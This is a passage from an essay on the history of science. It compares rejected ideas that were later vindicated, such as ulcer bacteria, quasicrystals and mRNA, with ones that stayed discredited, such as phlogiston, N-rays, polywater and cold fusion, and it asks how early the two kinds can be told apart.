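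Semmelweis died in an asylum in 1865. Joseph Lister began publishing his results with antiseptic surgery two years later, and in 1879 Louis Pasteur identified bacteria in women with childbed fever. Doctors then had a cause they could see under a microscope, more than thirty years after the first chlorine washing. Quartz credits Semmelweis with proposing germ theory itself, although the same entry says the theory did not yet exist when he needed it. He was hardly an outsider, since he worked in one of Europe's leading hospitals and had its records to support his case.

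### Marshall and Warren and the ulcer bacterium

In 1979 Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's inflamed stomach. Most doctors believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there. Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981, and they studied 100 patients who were having endoscopies. At first they could not grow the bacteria. The laboratory threw out each culture after two days, but over the Easter holiday of 1982 one stayed in the incubator for about five days, and colonies appeared. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers (ulcers just below the stomach) had the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. So did 80% of those with stomach ulcers, according to Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005), in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*.

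The pair did meet resistance. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, reports that the Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting, but not Marshall's. The editor of *The Lancet* wanted to print their main paper but had trouble finding reviewers who agreed it was important. He published it anyway in June 1984.

Bacteriologists quickly accepted that the bacterium lived in the stomach, because they could see and grow it themselves. Specialists in stomach disease were slower to accept that it caused ulcers, and they had evidence for their doubts. As the physician Kimball Atwood explains in Science-Based Medicine, drugs that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. Acid clearly mattered, although the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, so there could also have been another cause. Finding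 the bacterium in patients with ulcers also did not prove that it had caused the ulcers, since it might simply thrive in damaged tissue.

Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacterium in 1984. According to Quartz, he wanted to prove that it caused ulcers, but he developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, which cleared up without turning into an ulcer. The experiment was good evidence that the bacterium causes gastritis, but it did not establish whether the bacterium also causes ulcers.

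In 1985 and 1986, Marshall, Warren and their colleagues enrolled 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and a *Helicobacter pylori* infection in a clinical trial. Each patient received either an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth compound that attacks the bacterium, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who were free of the bacterium and 61% of those who still had it. Over the next year, the ulcer returned in 21% of the patients without the infection and 84% of those with it.

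Critics objected that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, such as by protecting the stomach lining. It also darkens the stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting. A 1993 Austrian trial avoided both problems by leaving bismuth out. Ulcers returned in 85% of patients who received only an acid-reducing drug, but in 2% of those who also received antibiotics. In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health reviewed the evidence. Its statement, *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease*, recommended that infected ulcer patients take antibiotics along with acid-reducing drugs, even for a first ulcer.

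Atwood argued in a 2004 essay for *Skeptical Inquirer* that this was quick for a claim that needed clinical trials. The dates mostly support him. Researchers had to choose the drugs, treat the patients and wait at least a year to see whose ulcers came back. The panel met only a year after the trial that answered the main objection. But treatment changed more slowly than expert opinion. Kao (2020) reports that only a small fraction of ulcer patients were receiving antibiotics when the panel met. More money and interest might also have produced the decisive trial sooner, since it could have been designed the same way before the 1990s.

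Barry Marshall was new to the field and Perth was far from the main centres of research, but he and Robin Warren were hospital doctors with laboratories, patients and supportive colleagues. Marshall thought his inexperience helped, because he had less dogma to unlearn.

### The Greek doctor who was right too early

John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, had reached a similar conclusion in 1958. He treated ulcers with a pill that combined antibiotics and vitamin A, and eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, the Greek authorities refused to approve the pill, and a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, two years before Marshall and Warren grew the bacterium.

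Lykoudis had the right idea but little evidence that others could check. His notes did not record what happened to each patient, and he never identified the bacterium. Doctors had no simple, safe way to take samples from a living patient's stomach until flexible viewing tubes became widespread in the 1970s, and bacteriologists were only beginning to learn how to grow such delicate organisms. Even in that decade, two British researchers saw spiral bacteria in 80% of their stomach ulcer samples but failed to grow them.

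Atwood compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American physician who treated cancer with diets, enzymes and coffee enemas. Both men relied on grateful patients, fought with regulators and asked for a fair test. When researchers tested Gonzalez's regimen on pancreatic cancer, the patients who chose it typically survived 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy. An official reading both men's letters would have had little reason to believe one over the other.

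That was a poor reason to refuse a trial, even though it justified not approving the pill. In 1967 Lykoudis proposed giving his pill to 50 ulcer patients in a state hospital and the usual treatment to another 50. Gorski says a workable trial at the time would have used X-rays before and after treatment to show whether the ulcers had healed. He doubts that Lykoudis had enough preliminary evidence to justify one. But the disease was common and the drugs already existed, so even a small chance of success might have been worth the cost of treating 100 patients.

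The astronomer Avi Loeb thinks many other good ideas have disappeared in this way. In Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full*, he compares the famous vindications to an ant in a kitchen, a sign that many more are out of sight. Lykoudis's case shows that this does happen. But wrong ideas disappear too, probably in far greater numbers, and historians could recognise Lykoudis as an exception only because Marshall and Warren later independently proved him right.

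### Shechtman and quasicrystals

In April 1982 Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, examined an aluminium-manganese alloy with an electron microscope. The alloy produced a pattern of spots with tenfold symmetry, meaning that the pattern looked the same after a tenth of a turn. Textbooks defined a crystal as an arrangement of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, and no such arrangement can have fivefold or tenfold symmetry, just as regular pentagons cannot tile a floor without gaps.

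According to Quartz, Shechtman spent two years looking for a mistake, and the leader of his group suggested that he read a textbook on crystals. One journal rejected his paper, but *Physical Review Letters* published it in November 1984. Other laboratories soon made similar alloys and saw the same patterns. Theorists could already make sense of these patterns using work from the 1970s by the mathematician Roger Penrose, who had found sets of tiles that cover a floor in an orderly pattern that never repeats. Atoms could be arranged similarly in three dimensions. The old theorem about repeating patterns was correct, but crystallographers had been wrong to assume that every orderly solid repeats.

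The most prominent critic was Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes. He proposed that Shechtman had seen several ordinary crystals grown together, which can imitate a forbidden symmetry. This suggestion was reasonable and testable. By 1987 researchers had grown quasicrystals large enough to examine with X-rays, and the results convinced most crystallographers. Pauling remained opposed until he died in 1994, but by then the International Union of Crystallography had changed its definition of a crystal to include quasicrystals. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in 2011.

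Most of the resistance to Shechtman's result ended about three years after publication. He was a trained specialist using standard equipment, and anyone with the right alloy and an electron microscope could check it.

### Karikó and messenger RNA

Cells use messenger RNA as temporary instructions for making proteins. Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist who moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 1989, wanted to put artificial messenger RNA into patients so that their cells would make a useful protein. The idea had some support, because in 1990 researchers in Wisconsin injected messenger RNA into the muscles of mice and the muscles made the protein it encoded.

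Funders doubted that the idea would ever be practical, because messenger RNA breaks down quickly and provokes inflammation, but few experts said it was impossible. Many funders preferred gene therapies based on DNA. In 2005 Karikó, the immunologist Drew Weissman and their colleagues reported that they could avoid the inflammation by replacing one of RNA's four building blocks with a slightly different version, which stopped immune cells from reacting to the RNA as an invader. The paper attracted little attention at first, but the companies Moderna and BioNTech later built on the discovery, and Karikó joined BioNTech in 2013.

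Large trials in 2020 showed that mRNA vaccines protect against COVID-19. In the trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, 8 people in the vaccinated group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in a placebo group of about the same size. Karikó and Weissman received the Nobel Prize in 2023.

She was neglected more than rejected. The method she proposed did not yet work well enough, so the reviewers who turned down her early proposals made no clear scientific error in doubting it, but they were wrong to give so little money to someone who might fix it. She was a trained biochemist at a major university, though without a secure position.

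### What the cases have in common

| Case | Sense in which an outsider | Evidence at the start | Main objection | What settled it | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener | Came from another discipline | Coasts, fossils, rocks, past climates | Weak forces; conflict with accepted methods | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor | 55 years from proposal |
| Semmelweis | Hospital doctor with a minority view | Death rates in two clinics | Claimed a single cause for every case | Antiseptic surgery and discovery of the bacteria | Over 30 years from first washing |
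| Marshall and Warren | Hospital doctors; Marshall new to the field | Bacteria in nearly all ulcer patients studied | Acid already explained ulcers | Trials of antibiotics | 10 years from main paper |
| Shechtman | Specialist with a minority view | Images from an electron microscope | Seemed to break a rule of geometry | Repetition by others, then X-rays | 3 years from publication |
| Karikó | University scientist without a secure post | Early animal results | Inflammation and rapid breakdown | Vaccine trials | 15 years from the 2005 paper |

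All six people had scientific or medical training and data that others could examine. None of their central claims had failed a direct test, although critics had refuted the forces Wegener proposed and had good reason to doubt that Semmelweis had found the only cause. New evidence settled every case. Acceptance came fastest for the result that other laboratories could most easily repeat and slowest for one that required a survey of the ocean floor.

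Five famous successes cannot show that these traits predict which new dissenters will be proved right, because many failures may share them. René Blondlot, who announced N-rays, was a distinguished physicist, and Jacques Benveniste was a trained immunologist who published his data. Even if every right idea came from a trained scientist, training would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 if 90% of wrong ideas did too.

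In all these cases, new evidence eventually settled the dispute in the idea's favour. This shared trait cannot help anyone judge a new dissenter, because when experts first reject an idea, nobody knows whether such evidence will emerge.

### The argument that science needs outsiders

Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* uses some of the same stories to argue that science should make more room for outsiders. It argues that specialists are good at refining a theory but become attached to it and stop noticing facts that do not fit, while newcomers have less to unlearn and may bring methods from other fields. The article recommends funding for scientists who change fields, earlier independence for young researchers, and open competitions.

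Its definition of an outsider includes people who are merely too young to belong to the senior establishment. Nearly every scientist is an outsider in that sense for a while, so we should expect outsiders to have made many great discoveries. Some of the examples also involve little rejection. Albert Einstein was working in a patent office in 1905, but a leading physics journal published his papers that year.

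The account of Wegener in Works in Progress is also too simple. It attributes his insight to his distance from geology and says that geologists had dismissed the matching coasts and fossils as coincidence. According to Oreskes, Suess had built a theory to explain the fossils, and geologists such as Holmes made some of the best arguments for drift. Specialists with new instruments settled the debate that Wegener started.

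The article's figures are better evidence than its stories, though the two bear on different questions. Among about 200 winners of major prizes in computing and neuroscience, the article lists 18 whose citations connected AI with brain science, and 14 of them had at least partly interdisciplinary training. But people who win prizes for connecting two fields are likely to have studied both, and the figure leaves out everyone with similar training who won no prize.

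Works in Progress also cites research on what happens after an eminent scientist dies. The scientist's collaborators publish less, while other researchers publish more, and their work becomes more likely to be highly cited. This suggests that powerful insiders keep some good work out of a field, but it does not show what share of the excluded work is good.

The most useful example is InnoCentive, a website where companies offer rewards for solving technical problems. From 2001 to 2004, 26 companies posted 166 problems they had been unable to solve, and within six months outsiders had solved 30% of them. People were more likely to succeed when their expertise was further from the problem's field. Because the companies listed the problems before anyone knew the results, the record includes failures as well as successes.

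Even so, problems that the companies' own specialists could solve never reached the website. The 30% is also a share of problems, so it does not show how many submitted solutions were wrong. That matters less on InnoCentive than in a dispute over a new theory, because a company can test a solution and pay only if it works. Asking outsiders is sensible for problems whose solutions can be tested this way, even if most of their ideas fail.

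## Case histories of rejected ideas that stayed dead

Capable, trained scientists with published data also championed phlogiston, N-rays, polywater and cold fusion. Nearly all specialists eventually abandoned each idea, and experts have not since accepted its central claim, although cold fusion has recently prompted new research. Comparing these failures with the successful cases makes it possible to check which features only the successes had.

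### Phlogiston

For most of the eighteenth century, chemists explained fire with a substance called phlogiston. The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory in the early 1700s from an older idea of Johann Joachim Becher's. According to the theory, anything that could burn contained phlogiston, and burning released it into the air. Charcoal leaves very little ash, so chemists thought it was almost pure phlogiston. They thought a candle under a glass jar went out because the air could hold only a limited amount of phlogiston.

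The theory also connected fire with metalworking. Roasting many metals in air turns them into a dull powder, which chemists called a calx. Stahl thought the metal had lost its phlogiston, just as burning wood does. Heating the calx with charcoal turns it back into metal, because, he thought, phlogiston passed from the charcoal to the calx. Smelters had been extracting metals this way for thousands of years without a good explanation. The theory could even explain why metals are shiny and easy to hammer, by supposing that the phlogiston they all contained gave them these properties.

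The theory could not easily explain why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from, since the metal had supposedly lost phlogiston. The French physician Jean Rey had discussed this weight gain in 1630, and in 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau published careful experiments showing that many metals gain weight when roasted. Guyton still believed in phlogiston and suggested that it was lighter than air and so buoyed up any metal that contained it. A few chemists proposed that it had negative weight, while others thought weight mattered less than the visible changes that the theory explained well.

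Antoine Lavoisier suspected that metals took something in from the air. In 1774 he sealed tin in a glass vessel and heated it until part of the tin became calx. The sealed vessel weighed the same as before, so nothing had passed through the glass. When he opened it, air rushed in, and the vessel became heavier by about as much as the tin had gained.

In the same year the English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. He called it dephlogisticated air, because he thought it had lost its phlogiston and could therefore absorb more from the candle. Lavoisier, who later named the gas oxygen, heated mercury in a closed volume of air for twelve days, until red calx had formed and about a sixth of the air had disappeared. When he heated the calx more strongly, it gave back almost the same volume of gas. He concluded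 that burning and roasting both combine a material with oxygen, and that charcoal turns calx back into metal by removing the oxygen, which explained the changes in weight without phlogiston.

Phlogiston's supporters had good experiments too. Priestley heated lead calx in hydrogen, then called inflammable air, and found that the gas disappeared as metallic lead formed. It looked to him as if the calx had absorbed phlogiston. Lavoisier replied that the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to make water, which Priestley had at first overlooked because he collected his gases over water.

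Most leading chemists had sided with Lavoisier by the mid-1790s, but Priestley published another defence of phlogiston in 1800 and still believed in it when he died in 1804. Some of his objections were sound. Lavoisier's supporters thought inflammable gas came from water, but Priestley had made some by heating charcoal with iron oxide, with no water in the mixture. The gas was carbon monoxide, which William Cruickshank identified only around 1800.

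The philosopher Hasok Chang argued in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists dropped phlogiston too early. Lavoisier's system had serious faults. He believed that heat was a weightless fluid and that all acids contain oxygen, though hydrochloric acid does not. He also had no replacement for phlogiston theory's explanation of why metals are alike. Chang thinks that chemists who kept working with phlogiston might have arrived sooner at ideas such as chemical energy, or even the electron, since a metal does give up electrons when it oxidizes. Chang wishes both systems had continued side by side.

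Martin Kusch, another philosopher, replied in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015). He objected that Chang had adopted the phlogiston camp's own view of Lavoisier, had reduced a complicated debate to two sides, and had little evidence that chemists changed their minds slowly. Kusch also thought that chemists at the time had overwhelmingly good reasons to prefer Lavoisier's account. Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman supported that last point in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (2017). By the theory's final decades, its supporters disagreed about what phlogiston was and where it went, and each of their several versions of the theory had its own problems.

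Chang's claim is about what chemists might have discovered, so the historical record cannot confirm or refute it. But physicists found the electron in 1897 without using phlogiston theory, which suggests that science lost little permanently when chemists dropped the theory. Phlogiston's likeness to electrons does not vindicate the theory, because chemists still reject its central claim that burning is the release of phlogiston.

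Phlogiston differs from the typical outsider's idea because it was once the accepted view. Lavoisier was the challenger, and Priestley became a dissenter only because he kept defending phlogiston after the consensus changed. The case therefore belongs with accepted theories that were later overturned, and philosophers mostly use it to ask how far anyone should trust today's accepted theories.

### N-rays

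In 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy in France, was studying X-rays with a tiny electric spark as his detector. The spark seemed to brighten when the rays struck it, even when he used a quartz prism to bend them to one side. As far as physicists knew, prisms did not bend X-rays, so Blondlot concluded that he had found a new kind of radiation, which he named after Nancy.

In Blondlot's N-ray experiments, an observer sat in a dark room until his eyes had adjusted, then judged by eye whether a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen had become slightly brighter. Blondlot advised observers not to look straight at it. The eye is unreliable in such dim light, and the observer usually knew when the rays should be reaching the screen, so he could easily see the change he expected.

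Within about three years, a hundred or more scientists and doctors had published roughly 300 papers on N-rays. They reported that the rays came from the Sun, gas lamps and hardened steel. Augustin Charpentier, a medical professor at Nancy, reported that they also came from human nerves and muscles. But several prominent physicists in Britain and Germany could not detect the rays.

The American physicist Robert Wood, who like others had failed to see the effects of N-rays, visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904 and described the visit in *Nature* that month. His hosts first showed him a spark that should have dimmed whenever he put his hand in the path of the rays. Wood saw no difference, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then suggested that they watch the spark and tell him when his hand was in the way, but they could not.

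In the next experiment, Blondlot used an aluminium prism to spread the N-rays into a spectrum, as a glass prism spreads light into colours. A narrow strip of luminous paint moved along a scale, and the observer called out the positions where it brightened. These positions should have depended on the prism, because it sent different N-rays in different directions. Wood quietly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the bright places at the same positions as before.

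Observers normally knew what was in the apparatus, so their readings could have come from their expectations. When Wood secretly removed the prism, the observer kept reporting the readings he expected with it in place. Wood also secretly replaced a steel file that was supposed to help an observer see a dimly lit clock face by giving off N-rays near his eyes. He substituted a piece of wood, one of the few materials that Blondlot thought gave off no N-rays, and the observer still reported seeing the clock better.

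Blondlot had also published photographs of the spark, which seemed to take human judgment out of the experiment. But an assistant moved the photographic plate back and forth by hand to expose one part with the rays and another without them. Wood pointed out that someone who knew which part was which could expose one slightly longer without meaning to.

Interest in N-rays soon collapsed outside France and then faded there too. The French journal *Revue scientifique* proposed a simple blind test in which Blondlot would have to tell sealed boxes containing hardened steel from identical boxes containing lead. He declined, saying the phenomenon was too delicate. His reputation and the support of a hundred or more authors had counted for little against an earlier blind test that lasted a few minutes.

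### Polywater

In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin noticed that water behaved strangely after condensing in very thin glass tubes. Boris Deryagin, an established physical chemist in Moscow, took up the work. They placed freshly drawn tubes in air that was almost saturated with water vapour, waited a few days for liquid to collect inside, and let the ordinary water evaporate. Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, compares what remained to petroleum jelly. The substance was denser than water, boiled at about 300°C, and turned into a glassy solid at −50°C.

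Few Western scientists paid attention until Deryagin spoke at international meetings in the late 1960s. In 1969 Ellis Lippincott, Robert Stromberg and their colleagues in the United States published an infrared spectrum of the substance in *Science*. An infrared spectrum shows which frequencies a material absorbs, which depend on its atoms and the bonds between them. This one looked nothing like water's. The Americans proposed that the water molecules had joined into a network of hexagons, and they called the material polywater. Their paper set off a rush of research.

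Denis Rousseau, who tells the story in that essay, was one of the chemists who joined in. When he and Sergio Porto aimed a laser at a sample to measure its molecular vibrations, the sample turned into black char. Water cannot char, so the sample probably contained carbon. At Bell Laboratories, he found that some samples were up to 60% sodium, with chlorine and sulphate as well. Supporters agreed that his samples were dirty but insisted that theirs were clean. Deryagin had earlier given a similar answer when a Moscow colleague found fatty substances in 25 of his samples.

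Since supporters could always say this about someone else's samples, Rousseau tested the spectrum itself. He made polywater from heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy as the usual kind. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so the spectrum should have shifted if it came from bonds between hydrogen and oxygen, but it stayed the same. Then, after a game of handball, he wrung the sweat out of his T-shirt and measured its spectrum, which closely resembled polywater's.

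According to Rousseau, nearly all work on polywater stopped after he published the comparison in 1971. He concluded that organic matter had condensed on the surface of the new tubes. Deryagin accepted the general explanation in 1973, when he and Nikolai Churaev wrote in *Nature* that impurities were responsible for the strange properties. He had defended polywater for about a decade, but he withdrew his claim in print, which Blondlot and Priestley never did.

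There was also a theoretical reason to doubt polywater. If it formed so easily and was so stable, ordinary water should have been turning into it all over the world. Rousseau thinks supporters should have stopped to consider this. The measurements were less of a warning because they were quite repeatable. Different laboratories could get the same spectrum because they were all measuring similar impurities.

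### Cold fusion in 1989

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory cell. Fleischmann was one of the world's leading electrochemists. The two men had passed an electric current through heavy water between a platinum and a palladium electrode. Palladium absorbs hydrogen, so deuterium from the water collected inside the metal. In the best case, they said, the cell gave out four and a half times as much energy in heat as it took in. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing, because chemical reactions could not produce so much heat.

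Physicists knew that when two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they make a form of helium and release a neutron. Otherwise they nearly always make tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, and release a proton. Rousseau reports that the claimed heat implied about 100 trillion fusions per second. That many would have released enough neutrons to kill everyone in the room, but Pons and Fleischmann reported about a billion times fewer neutrons. They proposed that an unknown nuclear process was making most of the heat.

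Even those few neutrons were doubtful. Pons and Fleischmann had inferred them from gamma rays, but the peak in their published spectrum was at the wrong energy and was narrower than their detector could have recorded. Other laboratories found no neutrons above the natural background, and none could produce the excess heat consistently. Some found tritium, which Rousseau considers the strongest evidence for fusion, but by June 1990 researchers had traced it to contamination in the palladium. Pons and Fleischmann had also skipped the obvious control of running the same cell with ordinary water, which contains almost no deuterium, to see whether the heat disappeared.

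In November 1989, a US Department of Energy panel reported no convincing evidence that the heat reported in cold fusion experiments would lead to a useful source of energy. The panel advised against a special programme for cold fusion but favoured modest support for well-designed experiments. In a second review in 2004, the reviewers were no more persuaded, but they recommended further research on metals loaded with deuterium and on the particles they reportedly gave off.

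Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that scientists rejected cold fusion too quickly. Some of the three work in the field, which they disclose. One of their objections is that most of the failed replications in 1989 were not true replications, because Pons and Fleischmann had published too little detail for anyone to copy the experiment. By 1993, American and Japanese groups were reporting that excess heat appeared only when the palladium held at least 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms, a ratio that is difficult to achieve. In effect, they argue that scientists resisted the claim without refuting it.

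The missing details weaken the early failed replications as evidence, but they cannot explain the results from Pons's own laboratory. The physicist Michael Salamon and his colleagues measured the original cells there for more than five weeks and found no fusion products, whether or not the cells were producing heat. This does not rule out heat from a process that makes none of the usual particles, but supporting that claim would require very good measurements of the heat, and nobody has produced an experiment that other laboratories can reliably repeat.

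Messinger and colleagues also think the panel asked the wrong question. Cheap, clean energy would be so valuable that wrongly dismissing it could be a disaster, so they wanted the panel to ask whether there was convincing evidence against any interesting effect, not only whether there was convincing evidence for one. This is a good argument for funding tests, but a weaker reason to think the claim might be true. Anyone can promise enormous benefits, so a funder has to weight them by the chance that they are real.

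Their criticism of how scientists treated the field afterwards is more persuasive. A year after the announcement, the *Nature* editor David Lindley wondered in print whether mockery would have ended cold fusion sooner. Messinger and colleagues quote the physicist David Goodstein, who said in 1994 that mainstream journals almost never published papers on cold fusion. As a result, outsiders did not check the work, and the remaining researchers avoided criticising one another because they felt under siege. Bad work then flourished, which made any good work harder to find. Goodstein watched his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist, present the new results carefully to colleagues in Rome. They listened politely and seemed only to regret that such a good scientist had not given up on cold fusion.

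### Google's re-test and the experiments that followed

In 2015 Google formed a group, which grew to about thirty scientists, to find out whether earlier scientists had dismissed cold fusion too soon. *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative* puts the cost at about $10 million. The group worked quietly until 2019, when it reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence for cold fusion.

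One team tested the claim that nickel powder heated with a hydrogen-rich compound gives out extra heat. It ran 420 samples in instruments that could detect a surplus of about 10%, and detected none. Another team fired pulses of deuterium at palladium wires to check a report of extra tritium and found none. The group could not properly test the claim about palladium electrodes in water-based cells, because nearly all the electrodes absorbed less hydrogen than cold fusion researchers say the effect requires. The group thought continued scepticism was justified but would not rule out the phenomenon.

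The project led some of them to ask instead whether the metal around deuterium nuclei can change how often they fuse when something else is already making them fuse. Curtis Berlinguette's team at the University of British Columbia built a small machine to find out. It fires deuterium ions at one side of a piece of palladium, and some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. This is expected, since Mark Oliphant and Ernest Rutherford had done much the same in 1934, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025). On the other side, an electrochemical cell like the one from 1989 pushes in more deuterium.

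In *Nature* in 2025, the team reported that turning on this cell raised the fusion rate by about 15%. Berlinguette, in *The Thunderbird Reactor*, calls this the first reproducible demonstration that loading a metal electrochemically can increase fusion. The rate probably rose because the extra deuterium in the metal gave the incoming ions more targets to hit. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), the machine produces about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it uses, so it consumes about 15 billion times as much energy as the fusion releases.

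This result does not support the 1989 claim. Pons and Fleischmann said that electrochemistry alone caused fusion and produced large amounts of heat. In Berlinguette's machine, the beam causes the fusion and electrochemistry makes it slightly more frequent. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) notes that the team counted neutrons and did not measure heat. The New World's *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* concludes that the experiment is no evidence that Pons and Fleischmann were right.

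In July 2026, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues reported a stranger result in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*. Two nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged, and the chance that they will fuse normally falls extremely steeply as they collide more slowly. The team fired slower and slower deuterium ions at palladium and titanium. The fusion rate fell as expected until the collision energy reached about 2 kiloelectronvolts (keV), then stopped falling. At the lowest energy, 0.25 keV, it was more than 10<sup>18</sup> times the rate for nuclei outside a metal.

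That factor is so large mainly because the expected rate is so close to zero. At the weakest points the signal was 15 times the background, but the background was only 0.007 counts an hour, so the detector registered roughly one proton every ten hours. Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* quotes Jeremy Munday, one of the researchers, as saying the rate is far too small to produce energy. With so few counts, independent confirmation matters a great deal. Konrad Czerski's group in Poland had already seen a similar plateau with a different technique. The two groups' results agree well for palladium but differ for titanium.

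They also disagree about the cause. Karahadian and colleagues think electrons and defects in the metal may partly shield the nuclei from each other's charge. Czerski thinks the plateau comes from deuterium fusing at ordinary thermal energies. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) develops an explanation of that kind, in which each incoming ion melts a tiny track through the metal and fusion occurs there before the track cools, within tens of trillionths of a second. If this is right, the new work is closer to the 1989 idea than Berlinguette's result was, but the fusion still needs a beam to start it.

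In the same experiment, Karahadian and colleagues also ran something close to a test of the original claim. They loaded the metals electrochemically, left the beam off, and detected no protons or neutrons above the background. With the beam on, even the slowest collisions had about 10,000 times the typical thermal energy of particles at room temperature.

Research on fusion in metals has revived. The US government agency ARPA-E began a $10 million programme on low-energy nuclear reactions in 2022, and the same agency funded the July experiment, according to Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* (2026). Messinger and colleagues expect that scientists will come to see the early work on cold fusion as the clumsy beginning of a new field. Huw Price, one of the three, also thinks scientists have been too quick to dismiss the criticism that they were too dismissive of cold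 fusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026). They may be right about the new field, but Pons and Fleischmann would be vindicated only if experts accepted that a cell like the one in Utah produces nuclear heat, and no recent experiment has shown that it does.

### Spotting a failure early

If failed ideas had a recognisable early pattern, scientists could avoid wasting years on them. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, looked for one in the publication records of polywater and cold fusion. He counted 445 publications on polywater from 1962 to 1974 and 1,309 on cold fusion from 1989 to 2001. Both subjects boomed and shrank quickly:

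| Year of the boom | Polywater | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 (1969) | 246 (1989) |
| Second | 132 (1970) | 320 (1990) |
| Third | 129 (1971) | 177 (1991) |
| Fourth | 56 (1972) | 96 (1992) |
| Fifth | 13 (1973) | 96 (1993) |
| Sixth | 5 (1974) | 65 (1994) |

Polywater research ended completely, whereas a small group kept publishing on cold fusion, so Ackermann chose 2001 as a cut-off to give both subjects thirteen years. He then checked six indicators that he had drawn from earlier studies of fast-growing research:

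- **A few founding papers.** Both subjects had them, but Ackermann admits that this is almost true by definition.
- **A rapid rise and fall in the number of researchers.** Both subjects showed it.
- **Work spread over several disciplines.** Both showed it, though he had no figures for ordinary research to compare them with.
- **A rapid rise and fall in the number of publications.** Both showed it, and he considers this the best-supported indicator.
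- **Mostly short reports in fast-publishing journals.** The evidence was mixed. Such journals carried the majority of polywater papers in three of the thirteen years, but never the majority of cold fusion papers.
- **A growing number of authors per paper.** Neither subject showed a clear pattern.

Ackermann concluded that the first four were distinctive of failed booms, but he compared the two failures with scientific publishing as a whole, not with any successful booms. Research on pulsars, which are real stars, also began with a few founding papers and grew very fast, as he mentions. So did research on high-temperature superconductors. Fast early growth therefore shows only that a subject is exciting, and although the later decline does distinguish the failures, most scientists have already made up their minds by then.

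In a 1953 lecture, the Nobel laureate chemist Irving Langmuir described what he called "pathological science", in which honest scientists fool themselves. N-rays were one of his main examples. He listed six symptoms. The effect is barely detectable, and it hardly changes when its supposed cause becomes stronger. Its supporters claim great accuracy, propose fantastic theories, and answer every criticism with an improvised excuse. Their numbers rise until they roughly equal the critics, then dwindle to almost nothing.

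Rousseau reduced these to two, a weak effect and a readiness to ignore established theory. He added a third, which he thought most important, that the researchers avoid the experiment that could prove them wrong. He applied the label to polywater, cold fusion and Jacques Benveniste's work on highly diluted antibodies. The blood cells Benveniste studied release histamine when they react. His team found no histamine at high dilutions, but they looked for a new theory instead of accepting that the cells had not reacted.

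Henry Bauer, a chemist who turned to the study of science, criticised the label in *'Pathological Science' is not Scientific Misconduct* (2002). He argued that the scientists in these episodes behaved much as successful scientists do, and the cases in the previous section support this. A critic could have used Langmuir's list to diagnose Dan Shechtman, Ignaz Semmelweis and Alfred Wegener, since Shechtman contradicted a basic rule of crystallography, Semmelweis stretched his theory to cover awkward cases, and Wegener trusted measurements that were badly wrong.

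The list also misses some failures. Polywater's spectrum was clear and easy to repeat, so it did not show the symptom of a weak signal. The plateau reported in 2026 depends on about one count every ten hours at its weakest points, yet physicists have good reason to take it seriously because they know the background so well. Langmuir's last symptom, the loss of supporters, appears too late to serve as a warning. The word "pathological" also sounds like a diagnosis of the researchers, which encourages the kind of contempt that Goodstein saw cutting cold fusion off from useful criticism.

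Rousseau's third symptom is more useful because a critic can check it during the dispute. Blondlot refused the sealed boxes, and Pons dismissed Salamon's measurements. But stubbornness is evidence about the person rather than about the idea, and defenders of orthodoxy can be stubborn too. Linus Pauling, who took the orthodox side, never accepted quasicrystals.

### What separated the failures from the successes

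| Case | Leading supporters | Support at its height | What better tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | Many of Europe's leading chemists | Most chemists | Metals gain weight from the air |
| N-rays | A distinguished physicist | About 300 papers | Same readings without the prism |
| Polywater | Established chemists in Moscow and the US | 132 publications in 1970 | Same spectrum from heavy water, and a similar one from sweat |
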